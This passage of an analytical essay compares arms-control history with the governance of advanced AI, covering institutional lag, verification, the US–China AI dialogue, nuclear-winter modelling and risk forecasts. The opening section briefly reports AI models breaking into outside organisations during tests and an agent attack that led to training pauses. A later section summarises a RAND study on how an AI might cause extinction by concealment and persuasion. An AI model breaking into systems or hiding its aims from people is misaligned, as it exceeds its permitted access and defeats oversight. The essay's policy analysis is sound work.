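Companies responded first. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work with its most capable models.

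On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry co-ordination on the pace of development, and co-operation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. In Armstrong's model, a team that stops to take precautions risks being overtaken, so these pauses are evidence that real companies have more room for restraint than the teams in the model have. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

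On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a legally non-binding accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside auditors.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Measured from the release of GPT-4, the institutional lag would be short, at a little under two and a half years. But the Act exempts military uses and does not cap how capable a model may be, and no agreement limits what the United States or China may build.

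Such an agreement would be difficult to verify. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

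Brundage thinks inspectors could account for computing power, because advanced chips come from few suppliers and each chip can do a limited number of calculations a second. If a country could show how it had used nearly all its chips, little computing power would be left for a secret project. Rendall and colleagues expect this to work only for a time, since better algorithms will eventually need less hardware. They think sharing safety research is more promising, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons.

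### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China was willing to continue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

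In November Bessent described a direct channel that the United States and China could use to warn each other quickly about serious AI incidents. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel resembles the Moscow–Washington hotline. It could be useful if an AI system attacked a foreign network without its government's knowledge, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

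After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the talks included the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

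Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. During the same trip he said superintelligence should be watched carefully, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition, and that he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

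The two governments confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would take place on the 27th, evidently of November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). That date would have met the deadline set in September, but it is not clear whether the meeting took place.

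## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the eight cases, some had a binding limit within a few years, one took almost 25 years, and two still have none.

| Case | First deployment | First binding limit in force | Institutional lag | What the limit left out | Nearest approach to disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 1906 | Washington treaty, August 1923 | Almost 17 years | The number of cruisers | First World War, of which the race was at most an indirect cause |
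| Hydrogen bomb | Early 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, October 1963 | Just under 10 years | Underground tests, and the number and power of bombs | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Missile-warning computers | 1960 | Agreement on nuclear accidents, September 1971 | 11 years | Launch on warning | False alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 |
| MIRVs | June 1970 | START I, December 1994 | 24½ years | MIRVs themselves, which stayed legal | None known |
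| Missile defence | Late 1960s | ABM Treaty, October 1972 | A few years | Research, and better missiles to defeat the defence | None known |
| Autonomous weapons | 1980 (Phalanx) or 2020 (Libya) | None | 46 or 6 years so far | | None known |
| Automated nuclear command | 1985 | None | 41 years so far | | None known outside simulations |
| Most advanced AI | March 2023 | EU AI Act, August 2025 | 2½ years | Military uses, and how capable a model may be | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 |

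Several of these dates are debatable. The hydrogen bomb's lag is 11 years if we count from the Mike test of 1952 instead of the first usable bombs. The EU's AI Act binds companies rather than governments. If we counted only treaties that cap or ban the weapon itself, the figures for battleships and missile defence would stay the same, but the hydrogen bomb's lag would rise to about 40 years, because no treaty in force capped strategic warheads before START I.

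An average lag would be misleading because it would have to leave out the two cases that still have no limit, making institutions look faster than they are. Among the other cases, the lag has not grown steadily. The longest lag began with MIRVs in 1970, and one of the shortest began only a few years earlier with missile defence.

The last column is also uncertain because governments keep secrets. Still, the known incidents that came closest to nuclear war were a political crisis and a series of mistaken warnings. Strategists worried more about better guidance and extra warheads, but neither caused these incidents.

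### What brings a limit about

Frightening events have mostly helped agreements that diplomats had already begun to draft. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, but they had been negotiating since 1958. Hiroshima was far more shocking, yet it led to no treaty on the bomb for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals they would normally have thought naive. One was the Baruch Plan, which failed. The Washington and ABM treaties followed no particular scare, and governments signed them partly to avoid the cost of competing.

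Rivals can agree to limit weapons without having equal arsenals. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet both accepted the test ban. Mutual vulnerability explains such agreements better. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the superpowers could agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. They were not yet mutually vulnerable when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The American lead in testing MIRVs was a similar obstacle to banning them.

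Ease of verification matches the outcome in more of the cases. Outsiders could observe battleships, nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and the huge radars needed for missile defence, and treaties limited all three without foreign inspectors. Warheads inside missiles and software inside drones are much harder to check, and limits on them have come late or not at all. But easy verification is not enough. The United States could have monitored a ban on MIRV tests from outside the Soviet Union, and the two governments still did not agree on one.

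Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, put more weight on whether armed forces want the weapon. They listed 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and judged each by how much it changed what states did. They class six as plain failures. Five of these, including the popes' ban on crossbows, tried to restrict a weapon's use in war, and the sixth was a ban on submarines that never took effect. The list makes arms control look somewhat more successful than it has been, because it omits the Baruch Plan and most other proposals that nobody signed.

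In their account, a limit is desirable to a government when the weapon's horror or danger outweighs its military value. It is feasible when what it forbids is clear, states can comply and check that others do, and few states need to agree. Total bans have usually worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Submarine crews, for example, could not follow rules for sparing merchant ships once those ships carried guns and reported the submarines' positions by radio.

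Explaining why governments gave up a weapon by its low military value can be circular, since the main evidence that they did not value it is often that they gave it up. Missile defence avoids this problem, because McNamara was already arguing years before the ABM Treaty that it would not work. The disuse of chemical weapons is harder to explain by low value alone. Even the threat of gas is useful because it makes an enemy fight in masks, yet most armies have not used gas since 1918. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this largely to fear of retaliation in kind.

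### Fast procedures and slow treaties

Changes in procedure usually come much faster than treaties, because one organisation can make them without a rival's consent. The Joint Chiefs tightened the rules on warnings within days of the first chip alarm, and OpenAI announced a training pause within weeks of its agents' attack. Agreements that only improve communication can also come quickly, as the hotline did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends more of these confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid a war that neither wants. It suggests that the United States and China might agree to keep people involved in early-warning systems.

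There are exceptions. NORAD took longer to replace its computers than the ban on blinding lasers took to come into force.

Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success. The United States and the Soviet Union cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s without a treaty on such weapons, while armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty against it. However, informal restraint is easier to abandon quietly, and better procedures do not reduce the number of weapons.

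### What happens when power shifts

Treaties limiting the main rivals' forces have often broken down when one rival no longer liked its position. The Washington limits lasted 13 years, until Japan refused to accept a smaller navy than Britain's and the United States'. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, until the United States left because of North Korea and Iran, which were not parties. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. The immediate reason for its end was Russia's forbidden missile, but the United States and Russia also both disliked a rule that left China free to build such missiles. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that Cold War agreements were much easier because there were only two great powers, and that several collapsed as other countries became more important.

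Shifts in power can also make agreements possible. Talks on conventional forces in Europe produced no agreement in the 1970s and 1980s, then succeeded as the Soviet bloc was breaking up. Russia suspended its participation in the resulting treaty in 2007, after recovering some of its strength.

The most durable agreements forbid the same thing to everyone. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force for 65 years, the test ban for 63 and the Outer Space Treaty for 59. None fixes a ratio that a rising power could outgrow. They have also required little of most governments, which had no military need for weapons in Antarctica and could still test underground. The landmine treaty also applied the same rule to all its members, but five left when they thought they might need mines against Russia. Finland, one of the five, had suggested as early as 2014 that it might withdraw, as Scharre and Lamberth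 noted in 2022.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A treaty can also stay in force while a major party ignores it. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value and feared they could give smaller countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

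The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have weakened.

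Negotiators began work on an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives three reasons why governments have never agreed on such a system, all of which also apply to AI: the work involves private companies as well as states, the necessary skills have spread around the world, and most of the research has peaceful uses.

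Scharre and Lamberth class the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is fair in that no country now openly claims a right to these weapons, but the largest exception was one of the two superpowers. The convention also shows why institutional lag is not enough by itself, since lag measures when a limit began but not whether anyone obeyed it.

### Six views of how governments adapt

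Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons themselves make governments careful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he expected the weapons to keep spreading slowly, and noted that only seven countries had joined the nuclear club in its first 35 years. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called the weapons "a tremendous force for peace" because they make war so much more destructive. His theory predicts restraint in a crisis even without treaties, which fits the Cuban missile crisis and Russia's response to the attack on its bombers in 2025. The theory fits less well with the thousands of extra warheads that each superpower built after it could already destroy the other. India and Pakistan also fought a war over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, although they kept it limited.

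In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan replied that more nuclear weapons would make the world less stable. Fear of retaliation cannot restrain a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy has already launched. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This is a good reason not to rely on Waltz's theory for safety, though a single accident would not disprove his claim that leaders are usually cautious.

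Joseph Nye (1987) argued in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* that rivals learn. He found different degrees of learning in five areas, including the control of weapons and the stability of the arms race. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same ends, from complex learning, in which it changes the ends. Missile defence is the best example of complex learning. In June 1967 McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would speed up the arms race, and Kosygin could not see what was wrong with defending one's country. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. But a later American government withdrew from it, and the United States has since begun Golden Dome. Nye's account explains more of the cases than Waltz's if it allows that governments can also forget or reject what their predecessors learned.

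In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald attributed the non-use of nuclear weapons to a moral norm. The norm explains why the United States did not use them against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam in the 1960s and Iraq in 1991, which deterrence cannot explain. It has done little to stop governments from building nuclear weapons or planning to launch them quickly. It may also be weaker among the public than among officials. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers. More than half approved of the strike.

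John Mueller thinks the danger was exaggerated from the start. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he argued that the superpowers had no wish to repeat the Second World War and would probably have avoided another such war even without nuclear weapons. On his view, alarms should be less dangerous than they look, because leaders who do not want a war will look for reasons to doubt them, as the American officers did in 1979 and 1980. The argument is weaker for 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev did not want a war but lacked full control of their forces.

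Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, argues that law falls further behind technology over time, which he calls the pacing problem. The 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons support him, as does the speed at which AI improves. But his theory does not explain why the ABM Treaty banned space-based defences before anyone had built one. Marchant was writing mostly about domestic regulation. He recommended codes of conduct and other "soft law" because governments and companies can revise them quickly. Informal changes happened quickly in the eight cases, which supports his advice, at least for procedures.

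Daniel Deudney doubts that any of this is enough. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argued that once weapons can destroy whole societies in minutes, independent armed states can no longer keep their people safe. He proposed that states bind one another through restraints on nuclear forces that none could easily throw off, rather than form a world state, which he thought could become a tyranny. He would expect failures like the end of the ABM Treaty and the expiry of New START, because the parties were free to leave the treaties or let them lapse. But the test ban also lets its parties leave, and it has outlasted the Cold War. His remedy also has a practical problem, since the nearest attempt at it, the Baruch Plan, failed.

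### Which conditions AI meets

The ABM Treaty is a useful comparison for AI because superpowers agreed to it quickly while they were still bitter rivals.

| Condition | Missile defence, 1972 | Most advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few countries need to agree | Yes, two | Mostly, since two lead |
| The line is clear | Yes, numbers of sites and interceptors | No |
| Rivals can check compliance | Yes, by satellite | Perhaps, by tracking chips |
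| Governments doubt the military value | Yes | No |
| Rivals fear the same outcome | Yes, a costlier arms race | Partly |
| Governments control the work | Yes | No, companies do most of it |

The lack of a clear line rules out a general ban. Scharre and Lamberth compare a treaty against military AI to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to use industry in war. Governments of that period did restrict some industrial products, such as expanding bullets, but it took persistence. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, and many of the meetings failed. By this analogy, agreements on particular uses of AI are more likely than one on the technology as a whole.

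Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Because a weapon's owner can change its software after an inspection, Scharre and Lamberth consider three alternatives. States could regulate visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, but a rival cannot observe how a government uses AI in nuclear command. They could ban a physical type of weapon regardless of its software, such as all small armed drones. That rule would be clear, but it is hardly realistic when Ukraine alone planned to buy millions of these drones in a year. The remaining alternative is to track the chips.

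Scientists have sometimes invented a way to verify a particular treaty. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads emitted, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains. No comparable instrument yet exists for detecting an AI model's dangerous abilities.

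The most hopeful study of the problem is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He found that the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, although weaker early versions had serious ones. Before 1991, for example, international inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. Baker expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying agreements on AI that needs very large amounts of computing power, provided governments prepare in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a stolen or published model can spread without any new chips, as Hatz reports, citing Sastry and colleagues.

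Governments also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did, but Hatz finds that scholars repeatedly cite the lack of a similar consensus about AI. AI is also changing so fast that lessons from one stage of nuclear history may no longer apply by the time researchers have worked them out.

Matthijs Maas was more hopeful about norms and experts in a 2019 article on nuclear lessons for military AI, arguing that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The cases suggest that experts succeed mainly when leaders already have some reason to listen. Scientists helped persuade both superpowers that missile defences were a bad investment, but Oppenheimer's committee could not persuade Truman to decide against the hydrogen bomb.

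Maas's third lesson was less encouraging. He expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, so he thought assurances of meaningful human control were largely inadequate. Human control is the one limit on military AI that American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed. They give up little by accepting it, and it would not have prevented SAC's alert of June 1980, when people were in control throughout.

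## How likely destruction on a planetary scale is

Late and incomplete limits could allow a disaster, but that does not mean one is probable. The probability depends on how likely a large war is and how many people it would kill. Scientists can model the effects of a nuclear war, but they disagree about what those effects would be. Estimates of how often nuclear wars happen are based on 81 years of history and expert judgement.

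### From burning cities to famine

Most of the people who might die in a large nuclear war live far from any target, and the main danger to them is soot from burning cities. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight and cool the ground for years. Researchers in the 1980s called this a nuclear winter.

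Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food by the end of the second year, given the cooling from several hypothetical wars. The last column of the table compares that number with the 6.7 billion people in the countries they studied.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food | Share without food |
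|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

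Even in the largest nuclear war, the explosions would kill about 5 per cent of humanity, too few to count as a global catastrophe. This figure leaves out deaths from fallout and from the loss of hospitals, power and transport, so the real toll would be higher. Still, the case that a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity depends heavily on the effects of soot.

The death toll also depends on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, stored food runs out in the first year, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops, but that people eat half the grain that now feeds livestock. If countries instead shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone after any of the simulated India–Pakistan wars. That is very optimistic, but it means politics could account for most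 of the deaths in a regional war. Sharing food would not be enough after the simulated US–Russian war, which cuts crop production by about 90 per cent.

Some of the modeled wars are also larger than present arsenals make likely. The widely quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan requires at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. The two countries have roughly 350 warheads between them, and neither is known to have tested one that powerful.

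### The dispute over soot

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies of the smallest war in the table. Michael Mills and colleagues (2014) assumed that the fires would send 5 million tonnes of soot to a height of about 9 to 13 kilometres. They found that average surface temperatures would be the coldest in 1,000 years and that populated areas would lose 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone above them.

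In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires instead of assuming their outcome. They reported about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills's group had assumed, their climate model gave much the same cooling as the earlier work. The two groups therefore disagree far more about fires and smoke plumes than about the climate.

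Much of the argument is about how much fuel there is to burn. By one common standard, a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air, needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Reisner's group used data from an Atlanta suburb. Alan Robock, who worked on both the Mills and Xia studies, calculated with colleagues that this gave only 1.4 kilograms per square metre over an area the size of the one that burned at Hiroshima. Robock and his colleagues also objected that Reisner's group simulated only 40 minutes of fire and used dry air, which leaves out the extra lift that smoke gets when water vapour condenses.

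Reisner's group replied with new simulations, in which soot roughly doubled with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre but rose only about sixfold with 720 kilograms, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They added that Indian and Pakistani cities are mostly concrete, which would collapse into smouldering rubble. They also said their original study had overstated soot by assuming that all the burnt fuel turned into it.

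The 2018 study modelled an Atlanta suburb, which is a poor substitute for the centre of Karachi, so it cannot rule out a severe result. But the reply is good evidence that soot does not rise in proportion to fuel. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) used separate models for the smoke plumes and the climate. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the surface by 1 to 1.5 °C and that fires in suburbs would have little or no effect.

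The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, left the question open. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and is especially large for fires and human behaviour. It also thought many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. The committee judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's US–Russian war.

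Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike credible, and the threat is less credible if smoke from a successful attack could starve the attacker too. That may be true, but opponents of nuclear weapons have an interest in the opposite result, and neither motive is evidence of how well a modern city would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

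The dispute over soot affects the likely outcome of a US–Russian war less than it seems to. If Xia and colleagues overestimated the soot tenfold, the war would produce 15 million tonnes instead of 150 million. That is close to their 16-million-tonne case, in which 14 per cent of people have no food. If they overestimated it thirtyfold, about 4 per cent of people would starve and 5 per cent would die in the explosions, a total just short of a tenth before counting fallout. A full-scale war would therefore probably be a global catastrophe unless almost no soot reached the stratosphere or countries kept trading food.

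The smallest India–Pakistan war, with about 4 per cent of people starving, would be a terrible disaster but would fall below that threshold even on Xia's figures. Evidence about a collapse of civilisation is less direct, because these models do not include governments or industry. Losing nine-tenths of the world's crops would presumably cause one in much of the northern hemisphere. Australia, where wheat does fairly well in the simulations, might avoid it.

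### Extinction is much harder

None of these results suggests that humans would go extinct. Even the worst case leaves food for more than a billion people. RAND reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study of whether AI could exterminate humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team asked only whether an AI could succeed with nuclear weapons, diseases or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

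Vermeer's team concluded that an AI able to launch every nuclear warhead would still probably fail to cause human extinction. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Diseases were harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. An AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It could also, in principle, make the earth uninhabitable by releasing a few hundred million tonnes of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, if nobody noticed the factories producing them.

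For any of these plans, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is good evidence against extinction through a nuclear arms race, where the main danger is an unplanned war. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the team studied three known threats and could not test weapons not yet invented. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that, according to the study, AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it that aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

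### How small risks add up

If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to flying. A traveller with a 1 per cent chance of a long delay on each flight has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 100 flights.

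| Risk each year | Over 25 years | Over 80 years | Years until the total reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 12% | 33% | 138 |
| 1% | 22% | 55% | 69 |
| 2% | 40% | 80% | 34 |

Over a lifetime of 80 years, a war is unlikely if its annual probability is 0.1 per cent, but probable if it is 1 per cent.

### What 81 years without nuclear war show

Laplace's rule of succession is one way to estimate the probability of nuclear war from the record since 1945. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its estimated chance of happening in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without a nuclear war give a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent, for the next year.

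That figure is sensitive to the rule's starting assumption, which is that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible before any evidence. This amounts to expecting a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, produces 0.6 per cent. The rule also gives 1.2 per cent for anything that has not happened in 81 years, whether that is the use of a single bomb or a war with thousands, although the larger war must be less likely. And it treats 1962 and 1995 as equally dangerous.

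If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 5 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would have been under 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 92 per cent. This record is therefore strong evidence against a constant risk of 5 per cent, but it is little help in distinguishing 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

Putting 1.2 per cent into the formula for *P* as if it were a known, fixed risk is also a mistake. It gives a 62 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, whereas Laplace's method gives 49 per cent, because it lowers the estimated risk after each year without nuclear war.

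### The anthropic shadow

The record may also be biased, because people can study their past only if they survived it. Disasters that would have killed them are missing from their history. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes survivors underestimate the risk of extinction.

Suppose a world has a 50 per cent chance of a disaster, and one in ten worlds that have the disaster survives it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no disaster, 5 survive one and 45 are left with nobody to study the past. Historians in the 55 remaining worlds find a disaster in 5 of them, or 9 per cent, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

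Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas deny that this creates a bias, because survival is itself evidence. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible at first, one putting the yearly risk of a war that kills everyone at 5 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. Humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of surviving 81 years under the first theory and a 92 per cent chance under the second. On this view, survivors should now give the high-risk theory a probability of about 1 in 60. Those who think there is a bias reply that nobody could have observed anything but survival, so it is not evidence for either theory. Philosophers still disagree about how people should treat their own existence as evidence.

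The argument matters less for nuclear war than for extinction. Almost everyone would survive a war with a few bombs, and even in Xia's worst case more than a billion people would be left to record what happened. Survivorship bias therefore cannot explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It might somewhat affect conclusions about full-scale wars, because far fewer people would be alive afterward to look back.

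### What forecasters expect

Because the record is so short, researchers have also asked people for estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks of the coming century in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and published the results in 2023. Some were specialists in a particular danger, and others were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

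The table gives median estimates for events by 2100. Catastrophe has the same meaning as above, and extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
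| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that only 12 nuclear experts, along with 88 superforecasters, answered the question about a nuclear catastrophe. In their own, larger survey, they asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent.

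Ten million deaths is only about 0.1 per cent of humanity, so these figures do not measure the chance of a global catastrophe. The estimates are also imprecise. A war that kills 10 million people or more must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million or more. Yet superforecasters in 2022 put the yearly risk of the larger disaster at about 0.06 per cent up to 2050, while those in 2024 put the risk of the smaller one at about 0.05 per cent a year up to 2045.

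Williams and colleagues also asked what would change the risk. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25 per cent chance, and thought it would roughly double the risk. The median participant did not raise the estimate if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is the change that most worries people who fear that computing will make a first strike possible. The experts thought six modest policies would together halve the risk. One was a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which they gave a 15 per cent chance of being adopted.

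Other estimates are higher. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent, and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that estimate implied an 80 per cent chance that none would.

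A median forecast can hide enormous disagreement among forecasters. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

It is unclear whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. Experts know more about how weapons and governments work, but people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it for a living. Superforecasters have proved their skill mainly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record of accuracy on events that happen less than once a century.

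Their forecasts about AI progress are easier to check, and both groups expected it to be much slower than it was. In 2025 the institute reviewed the 2022 tournament's questions about how well AI would do on three standard tests by June 2025. Experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21 to 44 per cent, and superforecasters 7 to 20 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 2 per cent.

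This supports one part of the argument about military computing, that the technology moves faster than well-informed people expect, but it does not show that the forecasters were equally wrong about the danger. Across all the questions settled by then, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, and no link between people's accuracy and how much risk they saw.

### What would make "likely" true

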